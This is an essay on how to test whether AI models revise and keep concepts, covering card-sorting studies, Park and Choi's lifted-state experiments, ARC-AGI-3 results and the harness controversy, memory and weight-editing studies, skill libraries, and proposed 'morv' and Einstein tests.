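Psychologists have tested people in this way since 1948 with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Four cards lie on the table, showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The person places each new card with one of these four. A card with three green circles matches the stars by colour, the circles by shape and the crosses by number. The tester says only "right" or "wrong" and, after a run of correct choices, changes the rule without saying so. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM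 Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses a version for language models in which the rule changes after five correct choices in a row.

A perseverative error is a wrong choice that follows the old rule. Suppose the tester has just switched the rule from colour to shape, and a model sorts the next nine cards by colour, number, colour, number and then shape five times. The first error was unavoidable, since nothing had yet revealed the switch, and the second was a sensible guess. On the third card, the model returned to colour after feedback had ruled it out. The fourth error isn't perseverative in the usual sense, because number was not the old rule, but feedback had already ruled out number too. The 2026 paper uses a broader measure that counts both of these errors, the rate at which a model returns to any rule that feedback has ruled out since the switch. In this example, the rate is two in nine,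 or 22 per cent.

Some cards can hide the switch because the old and new rules give the same answer. A card with three green crosses matches the three yellow crosses by both shape and number. If it is the first card after a switch from number to shape, a model that still sorts by number will still be marked correct. The paper includes harder versions with ambiguous cards, either only at the start of a new rule or throughout the rest of it.

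Papers from 2025 report conflicting results. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that all the models it tested were much less accurate than people. People make far fewer perseverative errors once they have worked out the new rule, but the models kept making them no matter how many turns they had spent with it, even though the instructions had said that the rule would change during the test. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that a Gemini model and OpenAI's o4-mini were accurate and consistent. But every model except DeepSeek made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people did the reverse.

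A perfect reasoner would show the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show rigidity. After each switch, a perfect reasoner makes one unavoidable error with the old rule, which counts as perseverative on that paper's definition. It then has two rules left and picks the wrong one half the time, so over many switches it makes about twice as many perseverative errors as other errors. A tester should therefore leave out the first error after each switch. The errors in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* are better evidence of rigidity because they continued long after the models had been told that the old rule was wrong.

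*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for models that accept images. These papers tested different models, most of which have since been replaced by newer ones, so the card-sorting results are inconclusive for current systems.

Even a perfect score would not show that the solver can revise its concepts, because colour, shape and number are visible on every card and the solver only has to swap one ready-made rule for another. A tester could make the task harder by switching to a rule that puts each card with the one it has nothing in common with. Three green circles would then go with the red triangle. To find this rule, the solver would have to give up the assumption that sorting means matching, which the colour, shape and number rules all share.

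### Changing part of a rule and keeping the rest

After a switch in card sorting, the old rule is wrong, but more often new evidence gives reason to drop a rule only in some cases. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (Park and Choi, 2026) gives the example of Snow White, who learns not to let the witch in and later learns to let in a friend who is wearing the witch's clothes. She has to change her mind about the friend but keep turning the witch away. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, because a new fact can cancel a conclusion that earlier facts supported.

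It may be hard to keep the change that small in a neural network. Park and Choi suppose that a network reuses one internal component, which they call a lifted state, for all the inputs it treats alike in a given task. The state has a value, φ, that pushes the answer one way or the other. Each input activates the state to some degree, a, and the state contributes a × φ to the network's representation of that input.

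Imagine a network that has learned from examples to label even numbers "positive", using a state with a value of 10. The number 14 activates the state at 0.9 and 16 activates it at 0.8, so the contributions are 9 and 8. Now a trainer corrects the network by labelling 16 "negative". If training changes only the value of the state, from 10 to −10, the contributions become −9 for 14 and −8 for 16. The network has reversed its answer for 14 as well, though nobody told it that 14 was wrong. Park and Choi prove a limit on how differently a single state can treat two such inputs:

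|Δv(14) − Δv(16)| ≤ ε₁|φ₁| + ε₂|φ₂|

Here Δv is the change in the state's contribution, φ₁ and φ₂ are its values before and after the correction, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the gaps between the two activations before and after. In the example, the contributions change by −18 and −16. These changes differ by 2, which equals the limit of 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.

To change its answer for 16 alone, the network has to make 16 activate the shared state less, form a separate state for numbers like 16, or offset the change somewhere else. But the sharing is also useful, because it let the network label 16 when it had only seen numbers like 14.

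Park and Choi tested the idea with whole numbers up to 1,000, in two stages of 32 training examples each. They left out numbers that belong to more than one group, such as 10.

| Group | Label in stage one | Label in stage two |
|---|---|---|
| **Multiples of 2 but not 4** | Positive | Positive |
| **Multiples of 3** | Negative | Negative |
| **Multiples of 5** | Positive | Positive |
| **Multiples of 4** | Not shown | Negative |

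The researchers used seven open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 4 and 32 billion weights, and repeated the training on five random samples. In some runs they adjusted all the weights, and in others they used LoRA, a method that needs less computation and trains a small addition to the network. In a third version they kept the weights fixed and added up to eight of the negative examples to the prompt.

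After stage one, the models generally extended the rule for even numbers to multiples of 4. In stage two, most of them learned the exception and kept the right label for multiples of 3. But their accuracy on other even numbers fell and only partly recovered, even though the training data still included correctly labelled ones. Their accuracy fell less on multiples of 5. Both groups are labelled "positive", so a general drift towards answering "negative" should have reduced accuracy on both equally. Gemma 12B even improved on multiples of 5 when the researchers adjusted all its weights. Putting examples in the prompt had similar effects, and the models did better overall when the examples followed the order of the two stages than when the researchers shuffled them.

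Card sorting penalizes a system for changing too little, but here the models changed too much. It is less clear that a shared state caused this. With the overlapping numbers removed, every multiple of 5 ends in 5, but telling 14 from 16 requires the last two digits. The models may have confused the two even groups because they look alike rather than because earlier learning had tied them together. A tester could check by training a fresh copy on all four groups at once. If it confuses 14 and 16 just as often, the difficulty is in telling them apart and has little to do with revision. Park and Choi acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural and that nobody has yet located the states inside a model.

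Their design is still a good model for other tests because it includes cases similar to the exception. Someone who shows a system an almost weightless steel ball should then ask it about other hollow balls, solid steel and brass. A system that now expects steel beams to be light has noticed that its rule failed but misjudged which objects the exception covers.

### Games without instructions

Card sorters choose from three rules, and Park and Choi's models saw the right label for every training example. Players of ARC-AGI-3 have neither advantage. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released this benchmark of 135 small video games in March 2026. The model's only guidance is a short prompt saying that it is playing a game and should win.

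Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing happens between turns. She has to find out what the actions do and how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's launch paper, explains that the games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures and rely only on basic notions, such as that objects persist, things fall or bounce, and some things pursue goals. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

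The designers wanted every game to be new, and checked this with a test related to the minimum description length principle. They counted two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, including exploratory ones. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, with a small capped bonus for beating the person. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15.

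If people need ten actions on every level of a five-level game, and a system finishes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck, its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625)/15, or about 11 per cent. A system that finished all five levels but always took twice as many actions as people would score 25 per cent. A system can therefore score low because it worked out the rules slowly or because it never worked them out, so a tester should also report how many levels the system finished.

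To set the human baseline, the foundation recruited ten members of the public to try each game without having seen it before. The claim that humans can solve all the games means that at least two of the ten finished each one, because the designers dropped any game that fewer people finished. For each level, h comes from a player near the middle of those who completed it, such as the third best of five. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

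Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder, and the designers deliberately made them unlike the public ones. A score on the public games means little by itself, and to show this the foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves.

### How the early models failed

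When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of the launch paper. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. The analysis gives more useful detail about what went wrong than the scores do.

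The models usually identified what an action did but failed to work out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth move that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to paint the pattern the game required. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves testing those games' rules.

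In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 wrongly concluded that clicking teleported its character. The first level was forgiving, and Opus still finished it in 37 actions. It took this success as confirmation of its rule. The second level required pushing objects and matching their shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. GPT-5.5 had nearly the opposite weakness. It often mentioned the right idea but went on considering other games instead of acting on it. Both models scored close to zero, so a tester who saw only the scores could not tell which model had kept a wrong rule and which had failed to settle on one.

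This analysis relies heavily on what the models wrote about their own play, which may not be what determined their moves. AI tools first read the records, though people checked the findings. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so its explanations came from a separate run that encouraged it to describe its thinking.

### Who found the rules, the model or the harness?

Scores rose quickly over the summer. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new model reached 30.16 per cent in July and finished five public games that no model had beaten. The previous record was 7.8 per cent, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

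Both figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and are for the semi-private games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Under it, a model keeps the notes it writes but loses its private reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record of the game when it grows too long, a step called compaction. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before each move. The scores below are percentages.

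| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximum** | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| **High** | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| **Low** | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| **None** | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline figures come from different rows. At equal effort, the adapter added 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable score for Astra is 62.7.

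According to ARC Prize, the adapter stores and condenses what has happened but contains no rules, goals or strategies for any game. Astra had to discover those itself, and the adapter preserved a record of what it discovered. OpenAI had noticed in July that with the official harness Sol had to interpret each game afresh after every move, because it could see its past actions and brief notes but not its earlier reasoning. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, Sol also began to lose the oldest actions. When OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

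Memory alone wasn't enough. With similar harnesses, Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the easier public games and Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the harder hidden ones. But Astra scored much lower without its harness. Nobody can say how many of the 99.9 points came from the harness, because the score depends on the model and the harness together. A tester can still report how the score changes when she changes the model and keeps the harness, or changes the harness and keeps the model.

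In the bottom row of the table, reasoning is switched off, so there should be little private reasoning for the adapter to keep. Yet the adapter still added more than 61 points, well above its gain at maximum effort. Compaction, or some other difference in how the adapter handles the history, may therefore matter more than the headline explanation suggests. In the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because it reasoned in the visible reply, which that harness preserves. ARC Prize could test both ideas by turning on one feature at a time.

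Other harnesses contribute much more than memory. A team at Duke University built one that let a model search its own history by running code, and developed it on a few public games. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game, but in another it scored 0 with or without the harness. The launch paper treats this as evidence that people had built a strategy into the harness that worked for only some games. The program that replays human moves is the extreme case, because people, not the program, found all the rules.

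It also matters who made each tool. People gave Astra a place to run code, in a harness called PRO-LONG, but Astra worked out what the code should do. It wrote its own programs for a maze game, starting with one for navigation and adding others for combat and for moving guards.

ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies and expects a truly general system to succeed with it. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended this choice when OpenAI published its own scores, arguing that a common set-up without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair. OpenAI replies, in effect, that its products keep their reasoning, so the test should let them keep it too. Both positions are reasonable because ARC Prize and OpenAI are judging different things. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, from October, also reports the complaint that rival developers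 cannot use the adapter. That affects who deserves first place but not whether Astra worked out the rules.

Someone evaluating a particular system should judge the model and harness together, provided she first checks what people put into the harness. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do badly at these games, and we wouldn't conclude that she couldn't revise a rule. But if the harness contains hints about the kind of game, some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote them. A good check is to freeze the harness before choosing the games. The result with the plain harness is still useful because it shows how far the model can get by deciding for itself what to write down.

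More recent claims need the same check. Strands Agents, which makes software for running models, says that Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent in its harness, while the official score was 30.16 per cent. *Schema* (2026) notes that outside researchers have access only to the 25 public games, so the two scores are probably not for the same games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 on hidden competition games, where a system must run offline on a single graphics processor for no more than nine hours. The paper attributes poor results to perception rather than planning. The launch paper reaches a different conclusion for large models, because Opus 4.6 could evidently read the grid well enough to score 97.1 per cent on one game once it had the right harness.

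Training may have helped Astra too. The launch paper describes how a company could generate huge numbers of similar puzzles, solve them and train a model on the solutions. It says this probably happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used those benchmarks' colour numbering in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Outsiders can't tell how much practice Astra had with similar games. Practice would not give it the rules of a hidden game, but it would make finding them less impressive.

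### Learning a rule or changing a concept

Astra finds rules that nobody has told it. With the adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize notes that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to work it out and then play about as efficiently as people. Blind search would not look like this. It is unclear whether Astra changes any concepts in the process.

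One argument that the system only selects rules is that the games' designers used only notions that every player already has. A player who discovers that one block moves as the mirror image of another learns a fact about the game, but she already knew what a mirror image was. On this view, the early models failed because they took whole games such as Tetris from memory, and the later ones succeed because they choose smaller pieces and combine them better. A player who replaces "clicking teleports me" with "clicking lets me push" changes her belief about what clicking does, but not what she means by "teleport" or "push".

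The case for conceptual change rests on what Astra writes down. In a game with jointed mechanisms that extend and rotate, it made up a compact notation, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". The 8 and 10 stand for colours, and each identifies a mechanism whose length Astra can change. Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, according to The Decoder. Astra's symbols group many states of the screen and support predictions, as concepts do. They might also satisfy the repaired version of Cao and Yang's criterion, since a one-line definition can shorten every later plan. Combining older ideas doesn't rule them out as concepts, since density also combines older ideas.

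For now, it seems safer to describe what Astra does as selection and combination. Astra could have written the same plans at greater length in ordinary words, so its notation may be only an abbreviation, which in Strößner's terms adds no power to draw distinctions. To find out whether the notation does more, a tester could translate Astra's notes into plain descriptions of the screen between one level and the next, and count how many extra actions Astra then needs. The tester could also check whether symbols from one game help in another that nobody designed with them in mind.

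The games also rarely require a player to revise her concepts. Later levels add mechanics and recombine old ones, so a player who correctly understood the first level can usually keep what she learned there. A harder test would change the rule without warning, as card-sorting tests do. For four levels, each coloured block would behave as a separate object. In the fifth, blocks of different colours would move together once they had touched, and the player could win only by treating them as one object. A system that only added an exception for each block would soon run out of moves, so to finish efficiently it would have to change what it counted as an object.

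## Testing whether a changed concept lasts

An AI system may have changed a concept if it works out, partway through a game, that two touching blocks now count as one object. The change matters much less if it disappears when the game ends. Whether it lasts depends largely on where the system stores it.

### The context window and saved notes

The context window is the easiest place to keep a new meaning, because a user only has to type it in. But the model has to process the definition again for every reply, and it may lose the definition even before a long session ends, when the harness drops or condenses older text. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that this condensing does much the same job as saving a note. In both cases, the model writes a compressed message for a later run of itself to read.

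Notes remain after the session ends, but the system has to find the right one. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, tested this with invented access codes. In an easy version, a keyword search found the right note for all 48 questions, and the model answered them all correctly. When the researchers added decoy notes, the top search result was wrong all 48 times. It was also wrong all 24 times when the store held both an outdated code and its replacement. A memory designed to replace old entries worked much better for corrections, and the model gave only the corrected code in 68 of 72 cases.

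Replacing an entry is harder when a concept changes. If a user redefines "heavy" as heavy for its size, every older note that contains the word is now misleading, although nothing in it looks wrong. The system would have to reread its notes and work out which ones used the old meaning.

### Training a model on new concepts

Developers can instead train a finished model on text about a new concept, so that the concept is available in every later session without a note. Researchers call this continual pre-training when the model learns from the new text as it did from its original training text, by predicting what comes next. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how well models retain concepts through this training.

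They took 500 concrete concepts, such as "dog", and 500 abstract ones, such as "love", and collected facts about them from a public database. They then gave each concept an invented name, so a model might read that some unfamiliar thing can run and has four legs. They trained four open models, with 0.7 to 8 billion weights, on these facts and then on unrelated fictional biographies, to see what the models would forget. The test questions used sentence patterns that had not appeared in training.

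The researchers measured learning and forgetting with logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words before it converts them into probabilities. A concept's learning degree is the average rise in the scores of the correct answers during the first round of training, and its forgetting degree is the average fall during the second. If the average score goes from 4 to 14 and then back to 9, the learning degree is 10 and the forgetting degree is 5.

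The amounts learned and forgotten varied widely from one concept to another, and the models tended to forget most the concepts they had learned most strongly. Some of this correlation arises because the score between the two rounds counts towards both measures. If luck raises that score from 14 to 16, learning and forgetting both go up by 2. Using one half of the test questions to measure learning and the other half to measure forgetting would remove much of this effect.

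The results on interference are more useful to a tester. Yao and colleagues trained models on each concept together with the 100 concepts most similar to it, 100 moderately similar ones or 100 dissimilar ones. GPT-2 Large, the smallest model, gave the correct answers an average probability of 58 per cent after training with the most similar concepts, 67 per cent with moderately similar ones and 76 per cent with dissimilar ones. The other three models showed the same order. Shared vocabulary did not explain the effect, which remained when the concepts had no words in common. This interference is a problem for conceptual change, which usually involves neighbouring concepts. A model that acquires the concept of density also has to keep the concept of weight, which training on density is likely to disturb.

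Training on related material first can also help. Training first on which things are kinds of other things raised later scores for synonyms and antonyms by 64 per cent compared with training first on biographies.

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing some of the old material into the new training. In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues taught GPT-2 Large recent facts about the real world and then trained it on the biographies. Without replay, the model answered only 2 per cent of questions about those facts correctly. Replaying a randomly chosen tenth of the old material raised this to 61 per cent. The score reached 69 per cent when the researchers instead chose material whose circuits, the parts of the network most responsible for handling a given concept, were especially densely connected.

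The study is weaker evidence about new concepts than its title suggests. When an invented name is given the properties of a dog, the model may link the name to its existing concept of a dog, much as GPT-3.5 linked a code name to Paris. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that completing sentences about a concept does not test much of what people do with concepts, such as combining them.

### Editing a few weights

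Further training changes a whole network, so researchers have looked for smaller interventions, such as knowledge editing, which alters selected weights to change a particular fact. Song and colleagues review two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT. The developers of these methods checked that an edit worked, carried over to other wordings and left other facts alone. Later researchers found failures that these short tests had missed, especially in long answers and in questions that need more than one step. For example, if an edit changes a company's location to Oslo, the model should also change its answer about which country the company is in. Making many edits also caused gradual and then catastrophic forgetting.

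A changed concept should have many more consequences than a company's move, so it is likely to be harder for these methods to handle.

Song and colleagues' own experiment shows how easily a tester can mistake a change in the weights for learning. They gave three small Qwen models a single training step on each invented access code. The models then assigned a higher probability to the right code, which is usually counted as progress, but none of them produced the code when asked, in 48 questions per model. A stronger update to the smallest model raised correct answers to 73 per cent, or 54 per cent when the question was reworded. However, it also reduced the model's score on checks that the update should not have affected from 98 to 10 per cent.

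### Whether any deployed model learns during use

Test-time training covers several methods that update a network during use, and many of them were never meant to make lasting changes. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, let one matrix in each of certain layers change as the model reads. Researchers call weights that change this way fast weights. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes them as memory specific to one sequence of text, while the ordinary weights stay fixed. Fast weights resemble a compressed context window more than long-term memory, so a model that uses them can fail a persistence test even though some of its weights changed.

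Other methods are meant to make more lasting changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes systems with a periodic "sleep" phase that moves experience from the context window into the long-term weights. In TTRL, a method described in *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), the model answers unlabelled questions and derives its own training signal from the answers. In SEAL, a method from 2025, a model writes its own training data and then trains on it. Researchers at Georgia Tech instead had another language model write the training material, which consisted of news articles and questions about invented future events. According to Inc. Russia, this raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 to 79 per cent, against 54 per cent for an alternative method, but looking facts up in a database still worked better for exact figures such as a hurricane's wind speed.

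In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues had an open model with 27 billion weights edit itself without any training. The model was given its marked answers to practice problems and could run code on its own weights to write in new values, test the result, and then submit or withdraw the edit. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent.

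An edit of this kind lasts without notes, but it looks more like curing a bad habit than acquiring a concept. On one problem, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it ran out of space, while the edited model gave an answer. The edited model ran out of space less often overall, which probably accounts for at least part of the gain. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes that the work has not been peer reviewed, and the newspaper had found no independent replication by late November.

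None of the leading general-purpose models appears to update its weights in conversation. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model it did a good job doesn't change its weights, partly to prevent malicious users from training it to be racist. Lawfare says that researchers have not made continual learning, or learning after the initial training, robust enough for these models. Companies do release updated versions, but outsiders know little about how often, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*.

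The closest case in public use is probably Composer, a programming model from the company Cursor. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how the company uses people's interactions with Composer as a training signal and can produce a new version every five hours. Whether Composer counts as a frontier model is debatable, since Cursor's *Composer 2.5* says that recent versions are built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each version is trained on many users' interactions at once, so a person who teaches Composer a new concept in the morning has no reason to expect it to apply that concept in the evening. Frequent updates also complicate testing. A tester who comes back the next day may be using a different model, so she should record the version each time.

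### Libraries of reusable code

A system can also store a concept as a piece of code. DreamCoder, a program from 2021 that learns to write other programs, does this in a repeating cycle:

1. **Solve tasks.** The system searches for short programs that solve a set of problems. Suppose it finds one that returns the largest number in a list, and another that returns the second largest by finding the largest, removing it and finding the largest of the rest.
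2. **Extract what recurs.** It compares its solutions and notices that the steps for finding the largest number keep appearing. It turns them into a function and adds this to its library if doing so shortens the whole collection.
3. **Solve harder tasks.** It can now sort a list with a short program that takes the largest number, removes it and repeats. Written out in the original vocabulary, this program might have been too long for the search to find.
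4. **Repeat.** The new solutions supply further fragments, so sorting may become a function in its turn.

DreamCoder also trains a neural network on its past solutions, and on practice tasks it generates from the library, to predict which functions a new task will need. Cao and Yang also mention Stitch, which concentrates on the second step, extracting functions from large collections of existing programs.

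Language models can store skills as functions, written instructions, folders that combine the two, or small trained additions to a network, according to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026). A stored skill helps with later tasks only if the system reuses it, and early systems hardly ever did. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined LEGO-Prover, which translates informal proofs into a form that a computer can check. It had stored more than 20,000 lemmas, which are small results that help to prove larger ones. Only 1,233 were in its input when it solved a problem, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions.

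The same researchers found that TroVE, which writes Python functions for maths problems, successfully reused a function three times in 3,201 questions. The reused functions tested whether a number was prime or a perfect square. When the researchers prevented TroVE from reusing anything, its accuracy on number theory rose from 25.8 to 29.0 per cent. They suspect that both systems owed their good results to something other than reuse, such as making repeated attempts and correcting mistakes.

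In a follow-up with newer models, *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) again found no word-for-word reuse of lemmas. With both GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover beat a simpler method given the same number of attempts. But each of its attempts used about six times as much computation with GPT-4o and 14 times as much with o3-mini, and LEGO-Prover's advantage disappeared when the computing budgets were equal.

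The tasks may be partly responsible. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues think that the maths questions given to TroVE were too varied for its functions to be useful more than once, and that standard Python libraries already covered what the questions had in common.

Reuse is more common in recent systems. In robotics experiments, *SEAR* (2026) found that Claude Opus reused 202 different skills a total of 660 times. Separate runs also produced the same skills under different names, which suggests that the skills reflect something about the tasks and not just the accidents of one run. But the final programs used only 16 to 21 per cent of the available skill files. *LAGO* (2026) reports that its agents took 79 to 86 per cent of their procedures from a library, but warns that this figure measures how often the agents retrieved procedures, not whether those procedures helped.

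Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, tried to measure directly how much a library of written skills helps an agent. They gave agents sequences of 100 related tasks in law, finance and healthcare, with feedback after each one. Some agents kept their earlier work and feedback and also maintained a skill library, while others kept the work and feedback without a library. The average scores across two models were 0.582 with the library and 0.585 without it, compared with 0.469 for agents that started each task afresh.

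Experience therefore helped, but writing it up as skills made no difference on average. Skills tended to help on tasks that required an exact answer and to hurt on open-ended ones, perhaps because the agent followed an old solution too closely. In a comparison of two models across five fields, GPT-4o built larger skill libraries than the newer GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less, which is a good reason not to treat library size as a measure of learning.

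### A persistence test with an invented concept

Song and colleagues recommend testing memory by asking for the information later and in different words, and by checking for conflicts and for damage elsewhere. A test for concepts needs the same checks, plus problems that can be solved only by reasoning with the concept. Suppose a tester invents the word "morv" for a jar that is either more than half full and open, or less than half full and closed. No ordinary word means this, and classifying a jar requires knowing both how full it is and whether it is open.

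1. **Measure the starting point.** The tester asks all the questions below before teaching anything. She then asks them with the definition in the prompt, to make sure that the system can solve them when the meaning is in front of it.
2. **Teach the concept and end the session.** She gives the definition and a few examples, closes the session, and records anything the harness saved. She starts a new session, preferably after some unrelated work.
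3. **Check recall.** She asks in several different ways what makes a jar morv.
4. **Set a new task.** Five jars stand on a shelf and two of them are morv. Someone opens every closed jar and closes every open one. How many are morv now? The answer is three, because changing the lid always changes whether a jar is morv. The system can work this out without knowing what is in any of the jars, but not if it remembers only that a full, open jar is an example.
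5. **Check related concepts.** She asks ordinary questions about open, closed, full and empty jars. She also teaches a second invented word for jars, such as "pell" for one whose lid matches its label, and checks that the system can still use both.
6. **Check unrelated knowledge.** She repeats a fixed set of questions on subjects such as geography and arithmetic, and compares the answers with those from before.
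7. **Remove or change what was stored.** She deletes the note or function and repeats the test. In another run, she gives "morv" a different definition and checks that the old one doesn't creep back.

In step 4, a system could get the right answer by subtracting two from five without understanding why. The tester should mix in problems where someone changes the lids of only the morv jars, so none are morv anymore, or moves all the jars to another shelf, so two are still morv. She should also use several invented concepts, since Yao and colleagues found that models learn some much more easily than others.

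The table shows made-up percentages of correct answers for two systems, one that saves notes and one that its developers trained on texts about morv jars. Both systems had the same scores before the teaching.

| | Before teaching | With notes | Notes deleted | After training, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | 0 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| **New jar problems** | 30 | 90 | 30 | 35 |
| **Related concepts** | 98 | 97 | 98 | 70 |
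| **Unrelated knowledge** | 95 | 95 | 95 | 94 |

The system with notes can still use the concept, but only while it has the notes. The trained system can recite the definition but can rarely reason with it, and the training has damaged its grasp of "open" and "full". A tester who checked only recall and general knowledge would have concluded that the training succeeded.

If the system stores functions, the evaluator should also count how often they appear in correct solutions to different problems. She should then block access to the stored functions and give the system the same amount of computing as before, since LEGO-Prover's apparent advantage came from extra computing.

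### Whether notes belong to the system

People disagree about whether a system that relies on saved notes has changed its own concepts. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* uses a definition of continual learning that includes saved memories, revised instructions and updated weights, if the improvement lasts. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes, and models better at using them, could make this kind of learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. The LessWrong essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* says that current systems cannot accumulate knowledge from experience as people do, however much they learned in training or can hold in the context window.

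In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for counting notes as part of a mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. By the same reasoning, a model's notes could be part of the system if they are always available and the model relies on them.

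But Otto's notebook holds an address, and he already has the concepts he needs to use it. A note about density is more like the definition on the pupil's card, because its reader may still have only the old, undivided idea of heaviness. Otto also knows to look up the museum because he wants to go there. A concept often matters when nobody has mentioned it, as when a person lifts a steel ball and realizes that it must be hollow. A system that searches its notes for "density" only when the word comes up would miss such cases.

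An ability that lasts may belong to the notes a system stored rather than to the system itself. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes robot skills that an AI system wrote and stored as packages of code and instructions. The code succeeded in 148 of 150 trials with no model running, and a different model following the instructions succeeded in 147 of 150. The paper concludes that the capability "resides in the package". That seems right for these skills, since the code works without a reader. It is less convincing as a general argument against notes, because a pupil who writes a good textbook chapter on density may understand density even though the chapter can also teach another pupil.

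Someone judging a whole product can reasonably count the notes as part of it, like the rest of the harness, provided the system wrote them itself and they are available whenever people use it. A harder requirement is that the system use the concept when nobody has mentioned it. She can test this by setting a task where the concept helps but its name never appears, such as arranging a shelf so that full jars are closed and nearly empty ones are open, changing as few lids as possible. The jars that need changing are exactly the morv ones, and a system that has adopted the concept should be able to identify them as morv without being asked.

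## Testing for new theories with models trained only on old texts

In the jar test, the tester makes up "morv" and the system only has to keep it, but for invention with selection, the last of the five questions, the system has to find a worthwhile concept itself. This is hard to test with the leading models because they have read about almost every concept a tester might want them to invent. One solution is to train a model only on texts from before a discovery, give it the evidence available at the time, and see whether it arrives at the later theory.

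### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested the best-known version of this test in February 2026. He wanted to know whether a system trained on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. The developers leave general relativity out of the training data, give the system earlier observations and some consistency requirements, and check whether it comes up with principles like Einstein's.

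Five researchers published a fuller protocol in May 2026 under the name "Einstein test":

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it, and nothing later.
3. The testers point the system to the problems that scientists of the time could not solve, without revealing which facts turned out to matter.
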